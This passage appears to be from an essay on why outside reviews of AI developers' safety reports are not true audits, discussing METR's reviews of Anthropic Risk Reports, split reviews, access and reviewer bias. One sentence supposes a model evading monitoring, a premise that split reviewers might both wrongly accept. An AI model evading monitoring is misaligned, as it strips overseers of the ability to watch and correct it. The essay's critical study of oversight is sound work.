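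A good reason not to call these reviews audits is that the reviewers have to choose part of the method themselves. An accountant can check a company's books because somebody else has already decided what counts as revenue. METR had to spend part of its 11 weeks deciding which models and dates to compare, and other reasonable choices gave quite different answers. Outside review would be much more useful if developers fixed their methods in advance, since reviewers could check whether a developer had followed its method and argue separately about whether the method was any good.

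Dividing the work between reviewers can also hide problems. Anthropic's policy lets different outsiders review different sections of a Risk Report, as long as someone reviews each one. That makes sense for subjects as different as virology and software, but the parts of a safety argument can depend on one another. If one reviewer accepts that a model can't evade monitoring and another relies on this without checking, they may both approve an argument that a single reader would have rejected.

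Where no law gives outside reviewers a right of access, they depend on the developer's goodwill. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. The company may have had good reasons, but it declined in the same month that it promised stronger outside assessment, so a developer can evidently support outside review in general and still turn down a particular reviewer.

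Finally, outsiders are biased too. METR exists because its founders worried that people could lose control of AI, and it says it wants to provide early warnings. Its donors presumably share that worry, and it doesn't lose sales if it raises a false alarm. These are reasons to expect METR to overestimate risk, but it has agreed with Anthropic's low ratings in every review of a Risk Report so far, though it has often rejected the reasons for them. METR may be keeping its bias in check, or its need for access may bias it in the other direction by roughly the same amount. Readers can't tell which from its published reviews, because the models it has reviewed were probably low-risk anyway. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use and Anthropic wants to keep using it.
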